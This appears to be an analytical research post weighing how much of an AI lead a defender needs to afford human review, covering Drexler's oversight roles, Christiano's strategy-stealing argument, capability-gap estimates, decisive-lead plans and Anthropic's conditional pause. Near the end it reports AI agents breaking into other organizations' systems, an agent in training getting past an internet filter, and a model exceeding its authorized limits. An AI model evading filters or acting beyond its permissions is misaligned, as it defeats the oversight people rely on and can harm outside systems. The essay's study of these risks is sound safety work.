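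As an invented example, suppose the chance of such a rescue is 5 percent each month, or about 26 percent over six months, and that handing over today carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If that risk is still 10 percent after six months, waiting reduces the overall risk to about 7 percent. Waiting makes things worse only if the later risk without a rescue is more than about 14 percent, including the risk that the rival strikes first. A defender with a shrinking lead may therefore still have good reason to wait.

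The argument for deferring also assumes that the leader is reasonable and willing to slow down. A company that intends to race as fast as possible could use the same arithmetic to excuse dropping its reviewers. And very fast AIs under one company's control could help its executives or its government seize power illegally. Review might not prevent this, because the people seizing power might also set the review rules.

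The company might also never hand over to its AIs. The AIs could then become much better at research without finishing the work any sooner, because it would still have to wait for human reviewers. The post's author thinks the overall case for deference is broadly right, but worries that a long chain of uncertain assumptions is a poor guide to action, and that simple rules, such as favoring transparency, might be more reliable.

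Greenblatt's views give no reason to think that a short lead is comfortable. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent in the situation with the most support for safety and 75 percent in the one with almost no safety effort. The situations differ in effort as well as time, so these figures don't show how much an extra month would reduce the risk. The draft roadmap, which assumes a responsible company in the lead, still calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of its plan.

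### Can people stay in charge without slowing the work?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that human oversight need not slow even very fast AI progress. He wrote before today's large language models and pictured advanced AI differently, as many specialized systems that provide services, with some of them helping to build better ones. In that picture, people can direct the process without taking part in every step.

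Drexler distinguishes three roles for people. *Participation* means doing some of the research themselves, so the process may have to wait for them. *Guidance* means setting goals and assessing results, and *monitoring* means watching the process so that someone can intervene if it becomes unsafe. He argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop, in which AI tools are used to make better AI tools, so neither has to delay it.

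Suppose the hospital's AI tests ten thousand firewall designs on a simulated network. The engineers choose the goals beforehand, check the computer's activity now and then, and examine only the best design at the end. This reduces the human share in the formula above to almost nothing, while the engineers still make the final decision about the hospital's real network.

Not all of the 25 years of work would need equally close review, and a defender that checked every intermediate step would waste time. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work at 100 times human speed, and the rest went at 10 times human speed because people reviewed it closely, the two parts would take 2.7 months and three months. The defender would finish in three to six months instead of two and a half years, depending on whether it could do both parts at once. But if only half of the work could go ahead without close review,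 the other half alone would take fifteen months.

The disagreement is mostly about how much of the work people can judge by its results. A test can show whether a firewall blocks an attack. But a plan for negotiating with a rival, or a new AI that will make decisions for years, can look good for a long time before it fails. Redwood Research's argument is about this second kind of work, which people can't check well at the end unless they have followed much of the earlier work.

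Drexler also limits his claim to basic AI technology, such as training methods and research tools. He says that applications with direct effects on the world raise different concerns and often need extensive human involvement. Those applications include installing the new firewall at the hospital and almost everything else a defender does to protect people. He doesn't specify what the monitors would have to look for, so he gives no estimate of how much of their time monitoring would take.

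Under monitoring, the AI keeps working while people watch, so this isn't an approval loop either. Monitoring works if mistakes stay inside the laboratory until somebody has had time to find them. In one month at 100 times human speed, the AIs would produce about eight years' worth of research, and the people watching could follow only a small part of it.

Drexler thinks that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, though he accepts that competition will push people to let AI control missiles and financial trades, where speed is critical. An AI able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead offer people excellent options, he thinks, and a leader with little time could scan the list and make a quick, instinctive choice. People can also approve very fast responses in advance, as part of a strategy they review slowly, as in American nuclear strategy.

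A list of options makes a decision faster, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the work needed to understand the decision. Suppose the hospital's director has five minutes to choose among three plans for rebuilding the network. She can pick the one that best fits the hospital's priorities if the AI describes all three accurately. But if the AI has overlooked the same weakness in each plan, her choice won't protect the hospital, and finding the weakness would take her much longer than five minutes. Drexler's argument works best when a leader is choosing between known costs and benefits, and less well when the leader also has to check whether the advice is sound.

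He expects surprises that require a completely new strategy at superhuman speed to be rare, especially if leaders have had excellent advice beforehand. That may be true in a fairly stable world, but in the forum post's example the rival's AI is about to improve very rapidly, so a strategy people approved one month could rest on false assumptions by the next.

Drexler also points out that some human involvement is valuable in itself, because design work includes finding out what people want. Only the hospital's doctors can say which records they would least like to lose during an emergency. Asking them takes a day that counts against the deadline, but skipping that conversation might produce a network that nobody could use.

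Both sides leave room for people to make the highest-level decisions. Redwood Research also wants the AIs to remain corrigible to a human group and wants people to keep long-term decisions, such as how the world should be governed. It accepts that people might keep the highest-level strategic choices too, but is unsure whether this would make the AIs any easier to trust with the rest. The two sides disagree about whether the people making those decisions can rely on the enormous amount of remaining work without having it checked.

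Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority because giving it up would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect companies to want to stay involved in decisions, but they think this will lead to a bad handover. In their forecast, a company never formally puts its AI in charge but keeps making it more capable until the people who are supposed to be deciding can no longer follow what it is doing.

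## How the margin for delay shrinks as rivals catch up

A defender that stops to review its work gives its rivals time to catch up. Stopping once loses it a fixed part of its lead, but having to stop for every new model can eventually erase a lead of any size.

### One pause or a slower pace

Suppose an AI company is four months ahead of a rival that moves at the same pace. The company has a *one-off delay*, pausing for a month to fix its security and then carrying on as before. Its lead falls to three months and stays there.

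Suppose instead that the company reviews each new generation of its model for a month before starting on the next, while the rival reviews nothing. The company's lead shrinks by a month with each review and is gone after four. This is a *growth penalty*, a continuing loss in the company's rate of progress.

The size of the penalty depends on how long the company takes to build a generation:

pace with review / pace without review = building time / (building time + review time)

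If a generation takes four months to build, a one-month review cuts the pace by a fifth, and a four-month lead lasts 20 months. If better AI tools shorten the building time to one month, the same review takes up half of the schedule, which halves the pace, and the lead lasts only eight months.

The company's testing delay reduces its lead only by the amount it exceeds the rival's delay. If the rival spends three weeks testing each of its models, the company loses about a week per generation instead of a month. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) thinks that American companies test their models much more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, and that this could hide about a month of their real lead.

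The company could also review each model while it builds the next. Every model would then come out a month late, but the delays wouldn't add up. This gets harder once the company uses each new model to help build its successor, because it must then either keep the new model idle during the review or let an unreviewed model do the research.

### Would 99 percent of the world's resources be enough?

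In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the best argument that a large majority of resources is enough. He imagines that AIs with their own goals control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AIs, and each group could copy whatever the AIs do. If the AIs invest in data centers, so does every group. Each group should then end up with about as much influence as the AIs, leaving humans with about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future.

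This works if humans can copy any strategy the AIs might use to gain influence. Christiano calls this the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The humans don't have to know yet what they want in the long run. They only have to gather influence they can use once they decide.

The argument relies on a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, every player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed prize among the players without favoring anyone. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above one, can secure at least that fraction of the prize on average. In Christiano's example, k is 100. The coalition does this by splitting into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and having each group choose its actions the way the opponents do. Since the rules treat all the groups alike,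 the opponents get the same average share as each group, which is at most 1/k.

The share of the prize a coalition is guaranteed shrinks in steps as the coalition gets smaller. With three-quarters of the players it can secure three-quarters of the prize, and with two-thirds it can secure two-thirds. Between half and two-thirds, it is guaranteed only half, and a commenter pointed out that in some games even a coalition of nearly two-thirds can't get more. Below half there is no guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which any united majority takes almost everything, so a defender that slips from 51 percent of the players to 49 percent could lose nearly the whole prize.

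Nobody in these games has to wait for approval. The theorem also requires the majority to know how its opponents choose their actions, which a real defender would have to find out. If the defender then spends a month reviewing what it has learned, the rival may have dropped its strategy before the defender copies it.

Christiano says the assumption "isn't really true", but he thinks it is close enough to act on. He lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may be able to build powerful AI without being able to make it do what they want. In that case, people couldn't copy the AIs' strategy even with 99 percent of the world's computers. Some of the other failures matter directly for defense. An AI doesn't need clean air or healthy people, so it could threaten to release a plague, and humans couldn't threaten the same in return. A small group that doesn't mind destroying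 the world could demand half of everything. If the AIs invest all their resources in the future while humans invest only a tenth of theirs, the AIs' 1 percent share could grow to about 10 percent of the influence.

Wei Dai, one of the post's commenters, raises an objection close to the problem of slow human approval, which is not on the list. The objection is that a corrigible AI respects its users' wishes even when they are mistaken, and a rival's AI can exploit those mistakes. One such mistake could be failing to understand a subtle strategy. If the hospital's director can't see why a rival is buying up a certain kind of company, she won't approve doing the same, even if her own AI understands the reason.

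Christiano replied that the AI would act on what its users would want after careful thought. He thought they would want something broad, such as more resources that stay under their control, and that the AI would know as well as any rival which resources were useful. Wei Dai suspected him of using two meanings of "what users want", a narrow one to argue that the AI is safe and a broad one to argue that it can compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems Wei Dai had in mind were only steps in training the AI that people would eventually use.

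If Christiano is right, the AI can act on its prediction of what people would approve, so it rarely has to wait for them. But then nobody checks the prediction before the AI acts. A defender that insists on real approval still faces Wei Dai's problem and also loses time.

Christiano's argument has no growth penalty, so we add one here. Suppose both sides reinvest what they have, and their resources grow exponentially at a rate *g*. Review lowers the defender's rate to *g* − *p*, where *p* is the penalty. If the defender starts with 99 times the rival's resources, its advantage after time *t* is

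99e^((*g* − *p*)*t*) / e^(*gt*) = 99e^(−*pt*)

The two sides are equal when this ratio falls to one, at

*t* = ln 99 / *p*

If resources double every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. A review process that reduces the growth rate by a tenth makes *p* about 0.069, and the rival catches up after 66 years. If review halves the growth rate, the rival catches up after 13 years. If resources double every month, the rival catches up after 66 months (five and a half years) in the first case and 13 months in the second.

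We can do the same for smaller advantages by counting how many times the rival's resources double before it draws level:

| Defender's starting advantage | Review costs a tenth of growth | Review costs half of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 10 doublings | 2 doublings |
| 16 to 1 | 40 doublings | 8 doublings |
| 99 to 1 | 66 doublings | 13 doublings |

An advantage of 99 to 1 takes about six times as many resources as one of 16 to 1, but it lasts less than twice as long. Any advantage lasts five times as long if review reduces growth by a tenth instead of half. A defender that is already far ahead therefore gains more by reducing this loss of growth than by extending its lead.

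The model assumes that the penalty never changes and that the defender does nothing to slow the rival. Christiano notes that a large majority could stop a minority from doing something dangerous, so it wouldn't have to rely on copying. But the defender can stop the rival only while still far enough ahead.

### How long real leads are

Several organizations measure how far one group of AI models trails another, though nobody can add up all the resources of two rivals. Epoch AI combines many test scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it used the index to estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't clearly better than it. The average gap was four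 months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher. A similar estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 gave three months.

Epoch thinks it may be understating the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public and private tests, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. At that rate, a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight.

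For a hospital, a model's hacking skill matters more than its general ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in this skill, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, came out in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but on simulated attacks against whole networks it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can run similar models without safeguards. It warns that the result doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were a much bigger step forward.

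In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months. It used a newer open-weight model and different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened.

The gap between the United States and China is similar, partly because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged between four and 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

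In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at writing the visible parts of websites. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

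The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to coding and agentic tasks. On Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. CAISI's preliminary estimate of its hacking skill came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models.

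By December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at about six and a half months, even though the United States had roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. But *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, says the performance difference has fallen to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. We can't tell from a percentage how long the rest of the gap will take to close, because the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain.

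Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but a defender needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two figures are the same if both sides progress steadily at the same speed, but they differ after a jump. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The 11-month estimate is roughly twice the backward-looking gap. It depends on past trends continuing and on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to infer because Epoch hadn't published one.

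A single company's lead over its closest competitor is much shorter. GPT-4 had a record run at the top of Epoch's index, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes, but no model has had a similar run recently. In the scores Epoch published in May, first place passed from OpenAI to Google on November 18, 2025, back to OpenAI on December 11, to Google again on February 19, and back to OpenAI on March 5. Google's turns lasted 23 days and 14 days. In most of these changes, the new leader was ahead by about a point or less, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it would be more accurate to call the companies level.

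The tolerable delay depends on who the defender is. An American company that stops for a month to review its model may fall behind another American company, but if all of them stop for a month, the group still has most of its lead over China.

We can also estimate how much extra review could slow a company before a rival starts to gain on it. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 points a year on Epoch's index, and Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese company, gains 16.2. Anthropic could therefore slow by about 35 percent before Z.ai started to gain on it. If a model generation takes four months to build, that allows about two extra months of review per generation. But Anthropic's trend depends heavily on the estimated score for Mythos Preview. Without that model, Anthropic gains only 18.1 points a year, which allows about two extra weeks. OpenAI gains 14.3 points a year, so Z.ai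 is already catching up with it, and any extra review at OpenAI would speed this up.

### Catching up by copying and theft

Chinese companies are much closer to the leaders than their computing power would suggest, partly because it's easier to follow than to lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far a company can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

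A rival can catch up by copying ideas. Companies publish some of their methods, researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies made their own within months, some with several times less computing power for training.

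Copying an idea takes time. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own models. Leaders can copy from followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. Epoch doubts that copied ideas make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

*Distillation*, as AI companies loosely use the word, means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. It doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation can save a company several times its computing power. That would narrow a tenfold gap a lot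 but not close it. The company still has to train its model by trial and error, and a much smaller model can't absorb everything the stronger one can do.

An estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, supports this. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's calculation that 16 times as much training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases roughly half of that lead. We should treat these figures as rough because they come secondhand from a market-news site.

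A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of lead time, each is worth about three and a quarter months before distillation. The United States would have to raise its advantage from 16 times to about 20 to make up for a one-month review, and to about 38 to make up for four. If distillation keeps erasing half of the gain, those figures rise to about 25 and 88. A larger compute lead can therefore offset a few reviews, but the advantage needed grows exponentially with the total delay.

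A rival that only copies the leader can't overtake it, which helps a cautious defender. If the rival reproduces each model six months after release, and the leader takes an extra month to review a model before releasing it, the copy also arrives a month later and the lead is still six months. So the growth penalty uses up the whole lead only if the rival can make progress on its own. Epoch says that inventing better methods is the only one of these approaches that gives a smaller company a chance to overtake, but it sees no reason to expect smaller companies to be better at it.

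A leader can make copying harder by keeping its best models to itself, though outside defenders then can't use them either.

Theft is much faster than distillation. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with them and enough chips can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each is one byte, a thief with a gigabit-per-second connection could copy them all in a little over six hours. Such a theft would erase a seven-month lead in capability overnight, even if the thief didn't know how to train such a model.

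After a theft, the defender would still have its compute lead, so it could run perhaps 16 times as many copies of the model as the thief. It might also move ahead again with its next model, unless the stolen one helped the thief speed up its own research. But a thief who takes a new model on the first day of a one-month review can use it for the whole month while the defender waits. A defender that plans long reviews therefore needs especially good security for models it hasn't released.

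Leads could also grow. Epoch expects that within a few years, companies with the most computing power will get a significant boost from using their best AIs as researchers. This could widen their lead even if their compute advantage stays the same. A company that keeps each new model idle until people have reviewed it would lose part of this boost.

### A rival can be dangerous before it draws level

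The defender may run out of time well before its lead reaches zero. An intruder less capable than the hospital's AI can still succeed if it finishes the attack before the hospital can respond.

Suppose an attack that would take two hours today takes half as long every six months, as rivals get better AI. The hospital needs 15 minutes to respond, including ten for human approval. The attack becomes too fast for it after

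halving time × log₂(attack time / response time)

which is six months times log₂(120/15), or 18 months. If the AI could act without approval, the response would take five minutes and the hospital would be safe for about 27 months. The approval step costs it about nine months.

These numbers are invented, but the formula has no term for the defender's lead. If the hospital's AI gets twice as good and nobody uses it to change anything, the deadline doesn't move. If the hospital used it to double the number of barriers, an attack would take twice as long and the deadline would come six months later.

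Epoch AI's October reports include a real case in which a model that was behind was still good enough to exploit security flaws. When developers of the Firefox browser repair a flaw, they publish the new code before users receive the update, so anyone who reads it can work out what the flaw was. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Epoch AI placed six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

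The defenders had already found these flaws and written the repairs, so a better AI for finding flaws wouldn't have helped. Users were exposed because the repaired code was public before they received it. A faster release would shorten that period, but somebody has to test the update first.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, which looks at commercial work rather than attacks, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that pushed Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. Uren (2026) had already interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, in June's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, as a sign that the agencies no longer expected to keep powerful hacking tools away from attackers.

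There is no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. Amodei has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She suspects the answer depends more on fear of losing the race than on measurements.

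We can at least work out what different leads would allow under simple assumptions. Suppose that

- the rival becomes dangerous at a level that is two months of its own progress below the defender's present level,
- the defender's preparations would take one month without review,
- they need ten reviews, one after another, and
- the rival keeps up its present pace and doesn't steal the defender's model.

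| Lead time | Time until the rival is dangerous | Total delay the defender can afford | Longest each review can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Already dangerous | None | None |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 7 months | 5 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 11 months | 9 months | 8 months | 24 days |

Google's last turn at the top of Epoch's index lasted about two weeks. The open-weight gap averages four months, and the gap between the United States and China averages seven months. scaling01 forecasts that matching Mythos Preview will take 11 months.

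A lead of seven months allows four times as much delay as a lead of four months, because the first three months are already committed in both cases. For the same reason, small errors matter most when the lead is short. If the rival became dangerous one month earlier than assumed, a defender with a four-month lead would have no time for review.

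## Strategies that rely on a decisive lead

Several well-known plans for advanced AI need a much larger lead than the hospital does. In these plans, the leading country or company uses its lead to decide who controls the technology, to make time for safety work, or both.

### What four plans want the lead for

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers when the first project to build very advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that this depends on how the project's lead over the second compares with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through it together, and none would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. If it lasts some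 months, either outcome is possible.

Suppose the second project is seven months behind the first. If a takeoff lasts six weeks, the first project finishes its takeoff more than five months before the second begins its own. If a takeoff lasts two years, the second project begins its own when the first is less than a third of the way through.

Bostrom also describes an AI that shows its user the likely results of an order and asks for confirmation before acting, a kind of approval loop. But he expects a fast takeoff, the kind most likely to produce a decisive lead, to leave people hardly any time to deliberate, which makes it the hardest kind to combine with human approval.

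In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first. He thinks a lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, could be militarily decisive. He also wants the lead for safety, because the United States could use part of a two-year lead for extra alignment work but would have no such margin with a two-month lead. He expects AI systems to do much of that work, under a project run by the US government.

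Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as a reward, until most of the world preferred to join. Amodei doesn't say how long this would take or how closely people would check the AI's actions.

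More recent versions of this plan focus on computing power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, but calls the American lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. Anthropic is more confident, and argues in a policy paper about 2028 that democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026.

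The fourth plan comes from a story, *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who didn't offer it as a recommendation. In the slowdown ending, one of two, the leading American company is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when it finds evidence that its best AI is working against it. It stops using that AI and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The government gives it other American companies' computing power to make up for the lost time, and a small committee of officials and executives stays in charge. By the time the company has an AI it can trust, its time advantage is mostly gone, so it has to rely on its lead in computing power.

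### The same months, counted twice

A leader who wants to act before its rivals become dangerous, and also to move slowly enough to stay in control, needs

time for caution + time to act ≤ time until a rival is dangerous

Suppose a rival will be dangerous in seven months, and building defenses and negotiating with other governments takes five. The leader then has two months left for caution. Seven months may be enough for either this work or a careful review, but the leader can't do both in that time unless they overlap.

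Some of the work can overlap. For example, diplomats can negotiate while engineers test a model. But if the new model is supposed to design the defenses, the design work has to wait for the tests.

Caution during the takeoff also makes the takeoff longer. Suppose the second project is seven months behind and the takeoff would last five months without pauses. The first project can pause for up to two months and still finish before the second one starts. If it pauses for three, the second project will be a month into its own takeoff when the first finishes. The first project may still keep its advantage, since it may be unbeatable before it finishes. But if it needs to finish before the second project starts, it can pause only for the difference between its lead and the length of an uninterrupted takeoff, which can be much shorter than the lead.

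Deployment may be a third use for the same months, because a model can't defend anyone while it sits in a data center. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American lead in computing power at about ten to one, which it equates to one or two years. It also describes a Chinese strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models and deploying them sooner in robots, drones and missile targeting. If China needed three months to deploy a new model and the United States needed a year, a nine-month lead in models would give the United States no lead in deployed systems.

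The value of a lead depends on what the leader is ahead in. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asks how a marginal advantage in a model turns into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

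### Who would give the order

Even a defender with time left over might not be able to use its advantage. Suppose the hospital's AI traces the intruder to a server owned by a company in another country. The AI could break into it and erase the intruder in a minute, but nobody at the hospital has the legal right to approve that, so neither a faster approval loop nor a better AI would help.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* applies this reasoning to very powerful defensive AI. An AI that does what its human controllers want is bound by the law, because its controllers are liable for what it does. The law might therefore forbid the controllers of a "good" AI from using it to stop a bad one. This objection is stronger against companies than against governments, which can change the law or act in secret.

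In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) says well-behaved AI could fail to protect people for reasons that include their lack of trust in it, attackers' advantages, and a lack of resources. One of the few solutions he considers feasible is a friendly AI that isn't corrigible, which wouldn't need anyone's approval to take a decisive measure. But somebody would have to approve building it, and that decision would be much harder to reverse than any single measure the AI took afterwards.

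The fullest version of the objection is Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, which assumes that the technical problem is solved and AI follows orders. Herd expects AI to improve so gradually that the first group to control a very capable AI couldn't just switch off everyone else's. The group would have to hack and sabotage other projects, then monitor the world to prevent new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war, and the group's leaders might not dare to try. If they failed or didn't try, other groups would get similar AIs, until somebody ordered one to hide, improve itself and attack first. Herd fears that the most ruthless person would be the one to give that order, since decent people hesitate longer before risking mass destruction.

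A commenter replied that two parts of this argument conflict. If whoever attacks first wins, the first group could already have carried out a decisive act. If a decisive act is too hard, a later attacker couldn't stop its competitors either. Herd agreed that the same abilities make both acts possible, but answered that a successful act can still be bloody, which leads good people, but not bad people, to put it off.

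I think the commenter is right about what the AI could do, but that doesn't settle what people would approve. The intruder and the hospital might have equally good tools for breaking into other networks, but only the intruder would be willing to use them. *Superintelligence* gives the historical example of the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and didn't use them to impose a world government. Bostrom suggests that human organizations often hold back because their leaders dislike large gambles, are content with less than total control or can't agree among themselves, and that an AI might have none of these reasons.

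Herd's later comments provide a better reply. After discussing the post, he added that the danger seems so obvious that the first groups to control such AIs will probably act before others can catch up, even at some risk. He hopes they would do this by declaring a worldwide moratorium, sharing the benefits of AI and enforcing the ban with as little force as possible. That would be much easier to approve than an unannounced attack. Officials could also discuss it in advance. A government that first considers the idea with seven months of lead and debates it for six has one month left to carry it out.

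Still, human approval is useful partly because people are reluctant to take drastic measures. If an AI misreads the evidence and recommends sabotaging a foreign data center, a frightened official who refuses may prevent a war. A defender who counts on that reluctance to stop bad drastic measures can't also assume that people will quickly approve good ones.

### Anthropic's conditional promise to wait

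Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, describes one use for a lead. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions matched levels of AI capability with required safeguards and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, whether Anthropic delays depends partly on its competitors.

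The main commitment applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In this version, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

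Anthropic's promise to delay uses the lead only for caution. The company doesn't promise to use the time to do anything to its rivals, and it may stop waiting once its lead is no longer significant. The appendix that contains the promise doesn't define a significant lead in months. A company seven months ahead could delay for four months if the threshold is three months, but for only one if the threshold is six.

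The need for clear evidence may matter even more. First place on Epoch AI's index has recently changed hands within weeks, so a company would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was about to match it. To get that evidence, it would need to know about its competitors' unreleased models, which they have good reason to hide.

A second commitment applies when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it does. The policy doesn't require a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong measures, although a hasty release would probably be most tempting then.

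Anthropic says it changed its promise to pause development because, if one developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if others made no similar commitments. But a commenter replied that the old text had read as an unconditional promise, so making it conditional was a massive change.

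Anthropic softened this in April. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the lead condition but adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. This permits a pause in a close race without promising one. The July version also changes what counts as highly capable. A model now qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a major cause. The second test isn't met if other factors hold progress to its usual rate, no matter how much of the research AI is doing.

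### Pauses that began with an accident

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks. Axios reported that the pause affected training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

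OpenAI's next pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

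All of these pauses followed incidents or worrying test results. Neither company said it had measured its lead and decided it was large enough to allow a pause. A two-week pause can be as long as a company's whole lead over its closest competitor, so the companies were apparently willing to stop even in a close race. Both were having trouble at the same time, which made pausing easier because a company loses less ground when its main competitor is also slowing down.

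A pause that starts after an accident is easier to apply than the lead condition because it doesn't require clear evidence about anyone else's progress. But it comes too late to prevent the first accident. That was tolerable at Hugging Face, which rebuilt its servers, but it wouldn't be if the first accident were irreversible.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

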